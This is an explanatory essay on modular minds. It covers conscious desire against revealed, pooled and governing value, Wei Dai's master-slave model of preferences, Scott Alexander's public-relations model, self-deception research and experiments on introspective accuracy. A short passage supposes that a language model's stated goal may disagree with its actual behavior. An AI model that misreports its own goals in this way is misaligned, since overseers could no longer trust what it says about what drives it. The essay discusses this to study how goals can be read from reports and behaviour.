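# Conscious desire and the value of the whole agent in modular minds and AI systems

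## What conscious desire, modules and the value of a whole agent mean

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, and a modular agent is one whose parts each pursue their own goals. People and some AI systems may be modular agents. What a modular agent consciously wants can differ from what its parts jointly bring about.

A schoolteacher sincerely wants to finish writing a history of her town. She has a chapter plan, has told her friends, and can explain why the book matters to her, but each evening after work she watches a television series instead. Finishing the book is her reported goal, meaning what she says she is trying to achieve. It is also, as far as anyone can tell, a conscious desire, meaning a want that she can report and use in deliberate reasoning. A person can have either one without the other, since she might talk about a book only to impress people, or want to write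 one and tell nobody. When the teacher says she would rather write than watch, she gives a stated preference. When she has a free evening and turns on the television, she shows the opposite revealed preference, meaning one that appears in choices she has to carry out.

### Modules, strict and loose

A module, in the loose sense used here, is a part of an agent with its own inputs and its own measure of success. One of the teacher's modules might track how much of the manuscript is done, another how rested she is, and another how she stands with people whose opinion she values.

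Philosophers of mind often use "module" much more strictly. Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book started the modern debate, gave nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reviews: a narrow subject matter, operation that the person cannot switch off, inner workings closed to introspection, speed (half a second or less), encapsulation, simple outputs, dedicated brain circuitry, characteristic ways of breaking down, and a fixed timetable of development. A system counts as a module if it has most of these to an appreciable degree. The most important is encapsulation, which means that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. This is why two equal lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

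Fodor confined modules to perception and language. He argued that forming a belief can draw on anything a person knows, and an encapsulated system has no access to most of that knowledge, so the systems that form beliefs cannot be modules. He took the same view of practical reasoning, which includes deciding how to spend an evening. In his sense, then, there is no module for wanting rest or wanting to write.

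Later writers deliberately loosened the term "module". Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules*, proposed starting from something like an "isolable functional sub-component", a sense wide enough to cover systems that generate new desires. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, define modules by functional specialisation and drop automaticity and encapsulation as criteria. Almost anything could be a module in this sense, but requiring a measure of success narrows the term somewhat. A circuit that detects edges in the visual image has a function, but it does not rank writing against television as a way for the teacher to spend the evening. The loose sense also does not specify where in the brain a module is, which is an advantage because most sizeable cortical regions take part in several different tasks.

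Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) object, in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, that the two camps have been describing the mind at different levels. At what they call the intentional level, there is a self who sees, decides and gives in to temptation, and Fodor's modules are whatever lies outside that self's control. In their example, a dieter wants to lose weight, but some of her own mechanisms don't serve that goal, so she is tempted by chocolate cake. At the functional level, there are only mechanisms, with no self separate from them. Pietraszewski and Wertz would drop the unqualified word "module".

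One can keep using the word and still heed the warning. At the functional level, mechanisms also produce the teacher's desire for the book, though we naturally picture her as a person who wants the book, plus some modules that get in her way. Her desire differs from the work of those modules in its connection to speech and reasoning.

### Conscious desire as access

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called that connection access-consciousness. He distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gave speech the least weight of the three because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have such states, though he thought speech was often the best practical guide to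 whether a state is access-conscious. Desires are among his paradigm cases. For both people and AI systems, the term "conscious desire" means a desire that is access-conscious. Calling an AI system's desire conscious does not imply that the system has experiences.

A desire can be ready to control action without controlling it. The teacher's desire can meet all three of Block's conditions and still be overridden every evening. Block also notes that a thought accessible at one time may be inaccessible at another, and by eight o'clock the teacher may not be thinking about the book at all.

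Information can also influence people who have no conscious access to it. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. The information affects their guesses, but they cannot reason from it. A desire could work the same way. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes uses "desire" broadly enough to include such cases. For him, it covers everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both, conscious or not, endorsed or not. He considers it nearly a tautology that the brain picks the more desirable of two available plans. By this definition, the teacher's stronger desire each evening is for the series, whatever she says. Her conscious desires are the subset she could report and reason from.

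Global workspace theory aims to explain how information gains this kind of access. Bernard Baars proposed the original idea in 1988, and *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) sets out the version that they and others have developed since. The brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. At any moment, a small selection of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processors, including those that produce speech, so a person can report it. According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), a visual stimulus gains access only if sensory circuits code it explicitly and the signal is strong and lasting enough to reach a wider network. Activity then "ignites" into a self-sustaining state across much of the brain, which Dehaene and Naccache say happens about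 a quarter of a second after the stimulus. Weaker signals die away in the circuits where they began. The workspace has a small capacity, and attending to one thing can keep another out.

The neural half of the theory is in dispute. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested it against a leading rival, using pass and fail criteria that proponents of both had accepted in advance. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the test had 256 participants and did not fully support either theory's central prediction. Workspace theorists had expected prefrontal ignition when a stimulus disappeared, but it did not occur. They have since published their own reading of the data. The result bears less on the functional half, the claim that some information is available for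 speech and reasoning while most processing is not. The functional half is also the one that applies to machines. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division inside language models. They also define it by function and take no position on experience.

### Three answers to what the whole agent values

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. If *u*(book finished) is greater than *u*(series finished), the agent prefers finishing the book. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares the average utility of each option, weighting each outcome's number by its probability. A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each situation, but not why. The teacher's policy might be to watch the series on an ordinary weekday and to write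 on the night before a deadline.

Byrnes avoids the term "utility function" for people because it is traditionally tied to inferring preferences from behaviour and suggests that a person's desires are consistent. Someone can desire both to start early and to stay in bed, but it would be odd to say that she assigns high utility to both, since a single utility function has to rank one above the other. Giving each module a utility function is less odd, because a module has a measure of success by definition.

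An agent with several modules and one body also needs an arbiter, the process that turns the modules' competing demands into one action. The arbiter might add up all the demands or select whichever is strongest at that moment, and it need not be a separate part of the agent.

Suppose the teacher has the three modules described above and four ways to spend an evening. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10.

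| Evening | Manuscript | Rest | Standing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all evening | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Write for an hour, then watch | 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Watch all evening | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to a writers' group | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 |

Her conscious desire follows the manuscript column, where writing all evening comes first. "Aggregate value" means the goal that an observer attributes to the whole agent, and the term has three senses.

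Revealed value is the ranking of outcomes that best predicts the whole agent's choices. The teacher spends nearly every evening watching, so watching ranks first.

Pooled value combines the modules' own goals, giving each a weight. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the three modules' scores for an outcome, its pooled value is *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃, where the *w*s are the weights. With equal weights, the evening with the highest pooled value is an hour of writing followed by the series.

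Governing value is the goal of the module that sets or edits the other modules' goals. Suppose a woman wants to write a book, and the module that pursues social standing produced that wish because people in her town respect authors. Her governing value is then social standing, and by that measure her best evening is one spent at the writers' group, where people already treat her as an author.

None of these three answers about the whole agent matches what she says she wants. She can keep choosing the evening with the lowest sum because the arbiter need not choose by sums. After a day's teaching, the demand for rest is the strongest of the three, so an arbiter that always follows the strongest demand will select television.

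Each of the three kinds of value has a weakness. Pooled value depends on the weights. If rest counts three times as heavily as the other two, watching comes first, with 30 against 28 for the split evening; if instead only the weight on standing rises, by a quarter, the writers' group wins. Nothing in the table fixes the weights or makes a 10 for rest worth the same as a 10 for the manuscript, and a collection of modules has a single utility function only under conditions that many collections fail to meet. Revealed value depends on which choices the observer sees, since a month of weekday evenings may give one ranking and a summer holiday another. Governing value exists only where some part edits the others.

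### Four ways of coming apart

The teacher's case, as it stands, fits four quite different explanations.

Her desire to write may be real but, on most evenings, weaker than her desire to rest. If so, we would expect her to write when her desire to rest is weaker, such as on a free Saturday after a good night's sleep.

Alternatively, the teacher's report may be false even though she is not lying. This can happen in a modular mind because people have access to the results of much of their processing but very little access to the steps. For example, a listener is aware of what a sentence means but not of the analysis of sound and grammar that produced the meaning. Someone who asks herself why she did something may therefore have to infer the answer as an outsider would, and Dehaene and Naccache point to well-documented situations in which people arrive at a fictitious one. Experiments would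 have to establish how often this happens with goals. In the teacher's case, the wish to finish a book would be part of how she describes herself but would not influence what she does, so she would make no progress on the book on her free Saturday.

The desire may also be real and effective, but installed by another part of her as a means to something else. Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes a two-part agent that works this way throughout, with a hidden part rewriting what the conscious part wants. This teacher would write on the Saturday. The difference would show only if her friends stopped admiring authors and started admiring marathon runners, in which case her interest in the book would fade and she could not say why.

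Finally, she may have no stable value to compare the desire with. Byrnes expects something like this wherever a learning process adjusts an agent's desires bit by bit, by rules of thumb, in a complicated world. The agent can then find the same plan desirable or undesirable depending on how she thinks about it. The teacher goes to her desk if she thinks of Saturday as "chapter six", but to the sofa if she thinks of it as "my one day off". A ranking of Saturdays that ignores how she is thinking about them will predict her behavior badly. An observer could still calculate a pooled value, but it would depend mostly on the choice of weights, and how far her conscious desire departs from what she values overall would have no definite answer.

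The explanations can combine. A concern for standing may install a wish that then loses to tiredness on every working day of the year.

### Reports and behaviour as evidence about goals

Goal specification means setting what an AI system should pursue, through instructions, rewards, examples or human judgements. Some of these methods reflect the teacher's conscious desire, and others reflect what she does. If she tells an assistant to help her finish the book, she is reporting her conscious desire. Approval is similar, because when she stops to judge a plan for the evening, she relies on reasons she can put into words, and so she approves the plan that includes two hours of writing. Imitation is based on what people do, so a system that learns from a record of her evenings learns to start the next episode. Reward also tends to reflect what people do when developers compute it from behaviour,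 such as hours watched, but a reward built from ratings is a form of approval.

More evenings of television and more sincere statements about the book would not settle the conflict, however many there were. Knowing which of the four explanations is true would help much more. If tiredness outweighs a real desire, an assistant that keeps the television off until nine may be helping her. If her report is false, the same assistant spoils her evenings because of something she once said. If the wish came from a concern for social standing, somebody has to decide whether the wish or its source should count, which no record of her behaviour can settle.

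The same problem arises when the agent made of parts is an AI system. A developer can ask a language model what goal it is pursuing or watch what it does across many tasks, and the model's answer may disagree with its behavior for any of the same four reasons.

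## A hidden part that sets what the conscious part wants

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, every interest the agent has comes from another part of it, and the schoolteacher's wish to write may have come about the same way. Wei Dai posted the model in December 2009 as a test for proposals to "extract" a person's preferences and put them into a well-defined, rational form. The agent is simple enough to describe completely, so readers can ask what the extraction should produce and whether that answer seems right.

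### The two parts and what they explain

The agent consists of two sub-agents, which Dai calls the master and the slave. The master stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind and the slave for the conscious parts. Plainer names for them are the hidden part and the conscious part.

The hidden part pursues health, sex, status and power for their own sake. These four final values never change, and a fairly simple utility function could represent them. The hidden part cannot move the body or speak, but it can make the conscious part feel pleasure and pain, for instance a burst of pleasure when the conscious part finds something tasty to eat. It can also change the conscious part's final values, and might make it obsessed with number theory because mathematicians can gain status.

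The conscious part chooses every action and produces all speech. Its final values are to get pleasure, avoid pain, and achieve whatever the hidden part has currently assigned. It normally has no information about the hidden part. Pleasure and pain simply follow certain events, which it learns to anticipate, and its other interests change from time to time for no reason it can find. The conscious part's current goals are the agent's conscious desires, and the hidden part's goal is the agent's governing value.

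This agent is sincere when it says that it does mathematics for its own sake and not for status, because the conscious part does the talking and doesn't know about the hidden part's status-seeking. The agent correctly reports what the conscious part wants but is wrong about why that part came to want it.

The agent also refuses wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward circuits directly to produce constant pleasure. It cannot quite explain why it refuses, even though it wants pleasure. The hidden part gives the conscious part a final value against becoming a wirehead, because a wirehead has little chance of sex, status or power.

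Power corrupts the agent easily. Before it has power, it can honestly claim to want power only for altruistic reasons. Once its position is secure, the altruism often disappears. For example, a politician built like this could sincerely make promises during a campaign and then break them in office.

Dai also thinks the model explains why people take up pursuits as different as abstract art and model trains, and why they later drop them. He says it leaves out akrasia, or weakness of will, entirely. In the model, the conscious part always does what it most wants, so as it stands the model can't account for a teacher who wants above all to write but watches television instead.

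### The number theorist

Dai's example is a number theorist who has a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that she should go into politics and philanthropy. Suppose the hidden part cares only about status, and each career yields the following invented amounts of it.

| | Status per year from mathematics | Status per year from politics | Goal the hidden part installs |
|---|---|---|---|
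| Years 1–10 | 8 | 3 | Prove theorems |
| Years 11–20 | 4 | 7 | Win office and fund good causes |

The hidden part follows the same rule in both decades. It makes her love whichever career *a* has the highest yearly status, *s*ₜ(*a*), in decade *t*. Her conscious goal therefore changes at the end of year 10, while the governing value stays the same. Over the twenty years she collects 80 + 70 = 150 points of status. Staying in mathematics throughout would have brought her 120, and staying in politics 100.

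She tells an interviewer in year 5 that she values mathematics far above politics and says the reverse in year 15, and she is honest both times. She proves theorems all day in year 5 and campaigns in year 15, so her revealed value agrees with her report at each date. Nobody studying her for a month would suspect a gap between what she consciously wants and what drives her life.

The gap shows only in a record that spans both decades, because no fixed ranking of the two careers predicts all of her choices. The observer can conclude that her tastes changed, or can look for a ranking of outcomes that stayed the same. Ranking more status over less predicts her choices in both decades. On that reading, her revealed value over the twenty years is her governing value.

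One switch is weak evidence that status governs her desires, though. She would also have moved to politics if she were bored with mathematics, or if she wanted money and politics paid better. Suppose that in year 21 a new proof makes number theory fashionable, so that mathematics yields 9 and politics 5. If status governs her desires, her love of mathematics will come back, as sincere as before, whereas boredom gives no reason to expect this. Distinguishing status from money would take another case, such as a well-paid job that people look down on.

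### Whose preferences to extract

Dai saw at least three possible answers: treat the two parts as a single agent, take the preferences of the conscious part alone, or find some compromise between them.

Treating the hidden and conscious parts as a single agent makes the hidden part's values the true ones. Any mind contains subroutines that work on subgoals. A subroutine examined on its own would seem to have its subgoal as a final value, but nobody counts such subgoals among the mind's real preferences. The conscious part's love of number theory is one such subgoal, because the hidden part uses it to get status, and Dai asks why it should get special treatment.

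One reason Dai gives is that perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and the hidden part is not conscious. But although the model's conscious part has access-consciousness, the model doesn't establish whether that part alone has experiences. In the discussion below his post, Dai wondered whether the hidden part might be conscious but unable to speak.

His other, practical reason is that the conscious part, which runs things from day to day, might overthrow the hidden part. For instance, while it still has altruistic goals, it could program an altruistic AI and switch it on before the hidden part deletes those goals.

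Scott Alexander had sided with the conscious part a few months earlier, in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan holds that much talk of self-control problems is a socially acceptable pose. On his account, a man who loses his family through drink may simply prefer drink, but he says he wishes he could stop because people judge an unrepentant drinker more harshly. Alexander replied that this account and the ordinary one describe the same arrangement, in which the conscious mind determines what the drinker says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. The accounts differ only over which preference to call real. If Alexander is right, observing the drinker further could not settle that question. He sided with the conscious mind because of its worth, since conscious minds have experiences, can be rational and can take morality into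 account.

Dai argued against this choice because the conscious part's preferences are neither stable nor consistent. The result of extracting them would depend on when it was done, and that element of chance seemed wrong to him. One commenter saw nothing wrong with it, since people fall in love partly by chance and, on reflection, want the person they love no less for that. Another asked what would happen if the extraction took place in childhood, since a boy whose values were permanently fixed at that age would spend his life on sweets and video games. A third replied that this might suit the boy well enough. This commenter was glad to have outgrown such tastes, but thought the change was a disaster, close to death, for the person he had been fifteen years earlier.

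The remaining option is compromise, which Dai associated with the economist Robin Hanson. Dai said he did not really understand the rationale for it. A commenter justified it by arguing that the hidden part adjusts the conscious part's goals slowly and imprecisely, and that the conscious part cannot anticipate the adjustments. Both would therefore do better if the conscious part's values were closer to the hidden part's and so needed adjusting less often. But the commenter added that a more unified mind would be less attractive, because a difference between what people profess and what they ultimately pursue helps them win friends.

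A compromise that takes a weighted sum of the two parts' scores also has the problem of timing. Suppose that on the last day of year 10, just before the rewrite, an observer works out which career would be better for the number theorist's next decade. The hidden part scores mathematics at 4 and politics at 7. The conscious part gives 10 to the career it currently loves and 0 to the other. If the hidden part's scores have weight *w* and the conscious part's have weight 1 − *w*, mathematics gets 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and politics gets 7*w*. Politics wins only if *w* is above 10/13, or about 0.77. The next day, after the rewrite, politics wins at any weight. With equal weights, the recommendation therefore changes overnight, just as the conscious goal does. To prevent that, the observer has to give the hidden part more than 10/13 of the weight, which comes close to treating its values as the only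 ones.

### A conscious part that makes a good impression

The conscious part of Dai's agent controls the body, so on any given day its words and actions agree. Real people often disappoint themselves, and Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, changed the model to allow for this. In his version, the hidden part controls actions as well as goals, while the conscious part directly controls only speech. The hidden part presents each action as the conscious part's own choice, and the conscious part then looks for a justification.

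Alexander compares the conscious part to a public relations agency. Drives for sex, status and survival do not win friends. Most people lie badly, so an agent that falsely claimed nobler motives would soon be caught. But an agent can wall off a small part of its mind, convince that part that it has only admirable goals, and let it speak. Listeners then detect no lie because the part that speaks believes what it says.

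If the agent's words had no connection with its deeds, other people would learn to distrust it, so the hidden part has to produce some good behaviour. Alexander imagines a man in love with a woman who admires people who care about the rainforest. Whether he donates depends on how much her good opinion matters to him, how much a donation would improve it, and what the donation costs. In symbols, he gives when *B* × Δ*p* > *c*, where *B* is the value to him of her believing that he cares, Δ*p* is the increase in the probability that she believes it, and *c* is the donation. If *B* is $500 and a donation would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, he will give anything under $100. If the charity's minimum donation is $1,000, he gives nothing but still sincerely says that he cares about the rainforest.

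The man's donations also have to convince his own conscious part. If he donated only while she was watching, he would notice and could no longer sincerely call himself an environmentalist, so he also gives a little when he is alone. Alexander calls this self-signalling and uses it to explain why he once crossed the street to avoid a beggar. Crossing made no sense if he wanted to give the beggar money or was content to refuse. According to the model, a direct request would have forced him to give up either the money or some of his belief in his own compassion, and crossing the street let him keep both. This works only while the conscious part doesn't notice it, and once Alexander had thought it through, he expected not to do it again.

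A conscious part that reasoned well about its principles would therefore work against the hidden part's interests. For example, someone who cares about the rainforest might conclude that she should cycle to work. Alexander suggests that the hidden part gains from a conscious part that reasons well enough to talk persuasively but seldom follows its principles to their conclusions. A person can then believe that saving a child's life, at an estimated cost of $900, matters more than a plasma television, and still buy televisions.

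He admits that he has no account of when the conscious part will openly criticise the rest of the mind, as when a nervous flyer calls her own fear stupid. He also thinks that signalling explains only one kind of akrasia, and that another comes from the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. The teacher, for example, may just be tired at eight o'clock, and not protecting anyone's good opinion of her.

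An observer can check the amended model more easily. Dai's number theorist shows a gap only over decades, but Alexander's donor shows one within a week. If the model is right, the donor should also give more when someone he wants to impress is watching.

### Self-deception in the service of deceiving others

Alexander's idea of the conscious part resembles an older one from the biologist Robert Trivers, that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that a person who believes his own story avoids the cues that betray a conscious liar and the mental effort of lying, and that others may punish him less if they find out. Their account doesn't require a second agent with plans of its own. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, they point to splits that psychologists already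 study, such as those between conscious and unconscious memories and between automatic and controlled processes.

Robert Kurzban's book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010) compares the talking parts of the mind to a press secretary, who defends a government more convincingly if he hasn't been told the awkward facts. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), extend the idea from individuals to institutions. They argue that people use schooling, medicine and charity partly to show off or display loyalty, while sincerely saying that their aims are learning, health and helping others. Dai's post credits Hanson's earlier writing as its main inspiration.

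Experiments give the theory mixed support. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* reports a test outside the laboratory in which observers overrated people who overrated themselves and underrated those who underrated themselves. That fits the theory, though observers may simply treat confidence as a sign of skill. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* describes an experiment in which participants reported less mental effort when deceiving themselves than when deceiving somebody else, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect. But in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) had people lie to one another in a group task, compared their success with personality measures, including one of self-deception, and found that the good liars were not the self-deceivers. This counts against the theory but does not refute it, because a general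 tendency to self-deception differs from believing a particular lie.

All three studies concern what people believe or how well they deceive. The distinctive claim in Dai's model is that a hidden process changes a person's goals as the rewards for different goals change. Evidence for self-deception makes such a process more plausible but does not show that it exists.

### Does anything in the mind play the hidden part?

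Some of Dai's readers thought the hidden part was actually evolution. Natural selection gave people their drives long ago and does not manage anyone's career. One commenter argued that a hidden part serving status could not be in charge of pain, since it would switch pain off whenever that helped its aims, and torture would not hurt. Mathematics also seemed a poor way for it to pursue status, because far more talent goes into the subject than the status it brings could justify. Even Newton, who gained enormous status, had no children. The commenter suspected that human obsessions come from a general mechanism that leads people to give sustained attention to any activity that others encourage.

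Dai replied that he did mean a part of the mind. If there is no such part, he asked, what delivers the pleasure and pain, and what changes people's interests in ways that seem purposeful? The reply has some force, because natural selection cannot respond to politics becoming more rewarding in the middle of one woman's life. If her interests follow her prospects, something in her head must be tracking them. But the commenter's mechanism could do that and change her goals without having a goal of its own, much as a habit forms. She would then have no governing value to extract. One way to test the two explanations is to look at a pursuit that friends encourage warmly but that brings no standing or power. People should become enthusiastic about it if the commenter's mechanism shapes their interests, but not if Dai's hidden part does.

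People cannot tell by introspection whether a hidden part changed what they want or they decided for themselves. One commenter said that his hidden part had "realized" that computer games brought no status in the real world and had removed the pleasure of playing them, so he stopped. Another replied that this sounded like a decision he had made himself.

Another objection is that the mind is a single system, and only some of its activity reaches awareness. A commenter who raised this with Alexander accepted that unconscious processing occurs and that she was sometimes in conflict with herself, but did not see why that meant she had two minds. Others thought it was harmless to divide mental activity into conscious and unconscious, but a mistake to credit the unconscious side with coherent aims and elaborate plans. Consciousness might do public relations as one job among many.

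Alexander answered that the two views make different predictions. If consciousness exists for reflection, the reasons people give for their decisions should be correct, but if it exists for public relations, those reasons should often be justifications after the fact. His critic replied that consciousness could serve both purposes. The complaint does count against picturing two little people in one head, but a governing value requires only a process that edits a person's goals by its own standard.

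In 2011 Alexander himself questioned whether unconscious processes have standards of that sort, arguing that they have tendencies but not preferences. A dieter who sees a cookie feels an urge to eat it, but he would feel no urge to press a button that teleported a cookie from the shop into his stomach, and he would happily press one that removed the urge. If he were distracted and forgot the cookie, he would not be sorry later. By contrast, a boy who wants to become an astronaut would press a button that made him one, refuse to press one that removed the wish, and be angry to learn that he had missed the deadline to apply. Alexander concluded that bargaining with the unconscious makes no more sense than bargaining with a tornado. If he is right, only the conscious part has preferences that a compromise could satisfy.

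Dai's hidden part would pass these tests, because it drops mathematics for politics when politics becomes the better route to status. Alexander's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that people contain such a part, but it doesn't refute the model's logic. The argument also supports the conscious part less than it first appears to, because the number theorist would refuse a button that erased her love of mathematics in year 9 but is glad to have lost it in year 11. Alexander conceded that conscious preferences have little influence on daily life, since people who say that helping others matters most to them give away far less than half their income.

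A remaining objection is that a theory of hidden motives can fit anything. It can explain a donation as signalling, and a refusal to donate as a sign that the signal was too expensive. One critic of Alexander's post compared the theory to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to planetary orbits to save a false theory. Another objected that without an account of how the two parts evolved, anyone can assign them whatever motives fit the data. Alexander replied that he had described the pressures involved, since people who could not signal would fail socially and people who signalled but never acted on it would convince nobody. He also knew of no simpler theory that covered as much. That is a reason to keep working on the theory, but not much of a reason to believe it.

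A commenter did predict from it that akrasia should be rarer when a person can impress others only by reaching a goal than when visible effort is enough. He was not sure that his own life fit this prediction. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) suggests comparisons as another way to learn about unconscious influences. A person who evaluates two options, together or one after the other, makes two unconscious judgments, and the difference between them gives some insight into what is influencing both.

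To test Alexander's version, researchers could offer the number theorist many pairs of jobs that differ in prestige and in small things such as the library or the commute. His version predicts that prestige will influence her choices without appearing in her reports. She would usually pick the more prestigious job, but cite the library when that job has the better library and the commute when it has the shorter commute. Testing Dai's version would take longer, because researchers would need to track whether people's love of a subject rises and falls with the prestige of the whole field.

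## How well people know what moves them

Psychologists have run many experiments that compare what influences people's choices with the reasons people give for them, though on smaller matters than careers.

### Reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed the early experiments and added several of their own. In one, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly.

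In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers expected this pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, learning the related pair doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead they said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

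People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact.

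Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer "why did you do that?" by judging what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than by recalling the process that led to it. For example, people would explain liking a stocking by its knit rather than its place on a table, because only the knit seems a plausible reason. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should identify the true cause whenever it is plausible, and an outsider given a brief description of the situation should be right just as often.

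Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a long job application, and the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

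| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a well-informed outsider's guess.

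In these experiments, the true cause was at least in front of the person explaining. That was not always so for the patients Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues studied, because surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech, and each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In the 1970s, the researchers showed one patient a chicken's claw on his right, where only the speaking half could see it, and a snow scene on his left, where only the other half could. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken and his left hand a picture of a shovel. He explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

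Gazzaniga called the process that produces such explanations the interpreter. The patient's explanation was certainly false, since the researchers knew that the snow scene had prompted the choice of the shovel. The case shows that the speaking half of the brain will fill a gap in its information with a confident story. It doesn't show how often other people have such a gap, because only a few people have had this operation and taken part in such tests, and an intact brain can pass the missing information between its halves.

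Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face in each pair was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other face. Participants caught only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the swapped face had. Others have since found this effect, called choice blindness, with consumer products, moral judgements and reports of symptoms.

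When people are shown a face they rejected and asked why they chose it, some cite features that only that face has. Those features can't be why they chose the other face, so at least some of these reasons came after the choice. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons in which these reasons did not differ significantly from the reasons people gave for their real choices in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity. A listener therefore couldn't tell the two apart on these measures. This doesn't make the reasons for real choices false, because a true account may sound like an invented one.

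The failure to notice is also open to interpretation. Participants might have forgotten which face they chose, though *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that poor memory is not enough to explain the effect. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports pupil-size and behavioural evidence of what it calls covert detection. This could mean that some process registers the swap without making it available for speech, as we would expect on a modular account. It could also mean that some people notice but are too polite or unsure to mention it.

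### Stricter tests of self-knowledge

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about which details would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that position might have been one of several causes, so shoppers who named another cause could have been right that it mattered more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argued that participants' ideas about what the experimenters wanted could explain the results.

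Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found clear evidence that the readers did know what had influenced them, and objected to the original statistics. One problem is that the study compared averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so. Both would be right, but their reports and the true effects would each average out to zero. Each correlation in the table was also calculated from only five details. Even if we treat those as an ordinary sample, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90.

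In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many claims about unconscious influence rest on poor tests of awareness. A good test has to give consistent results, ask about the information that actually drove the choice, come before people forget, and be sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. The stocking study may not have asked about the right information. Perhaps shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair that seemed no worse than the last. They would then end up choosing the rightmost pair by comparing quality. Position would affect the result only by setting the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said she chose by quality would have described her reasoning correctly.

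Newell and Shanks made a similar point about a gambling game in which players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. An influential study reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say which ones were bad. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail as the game went on, most could identify the good decks by the time they began to choose them.

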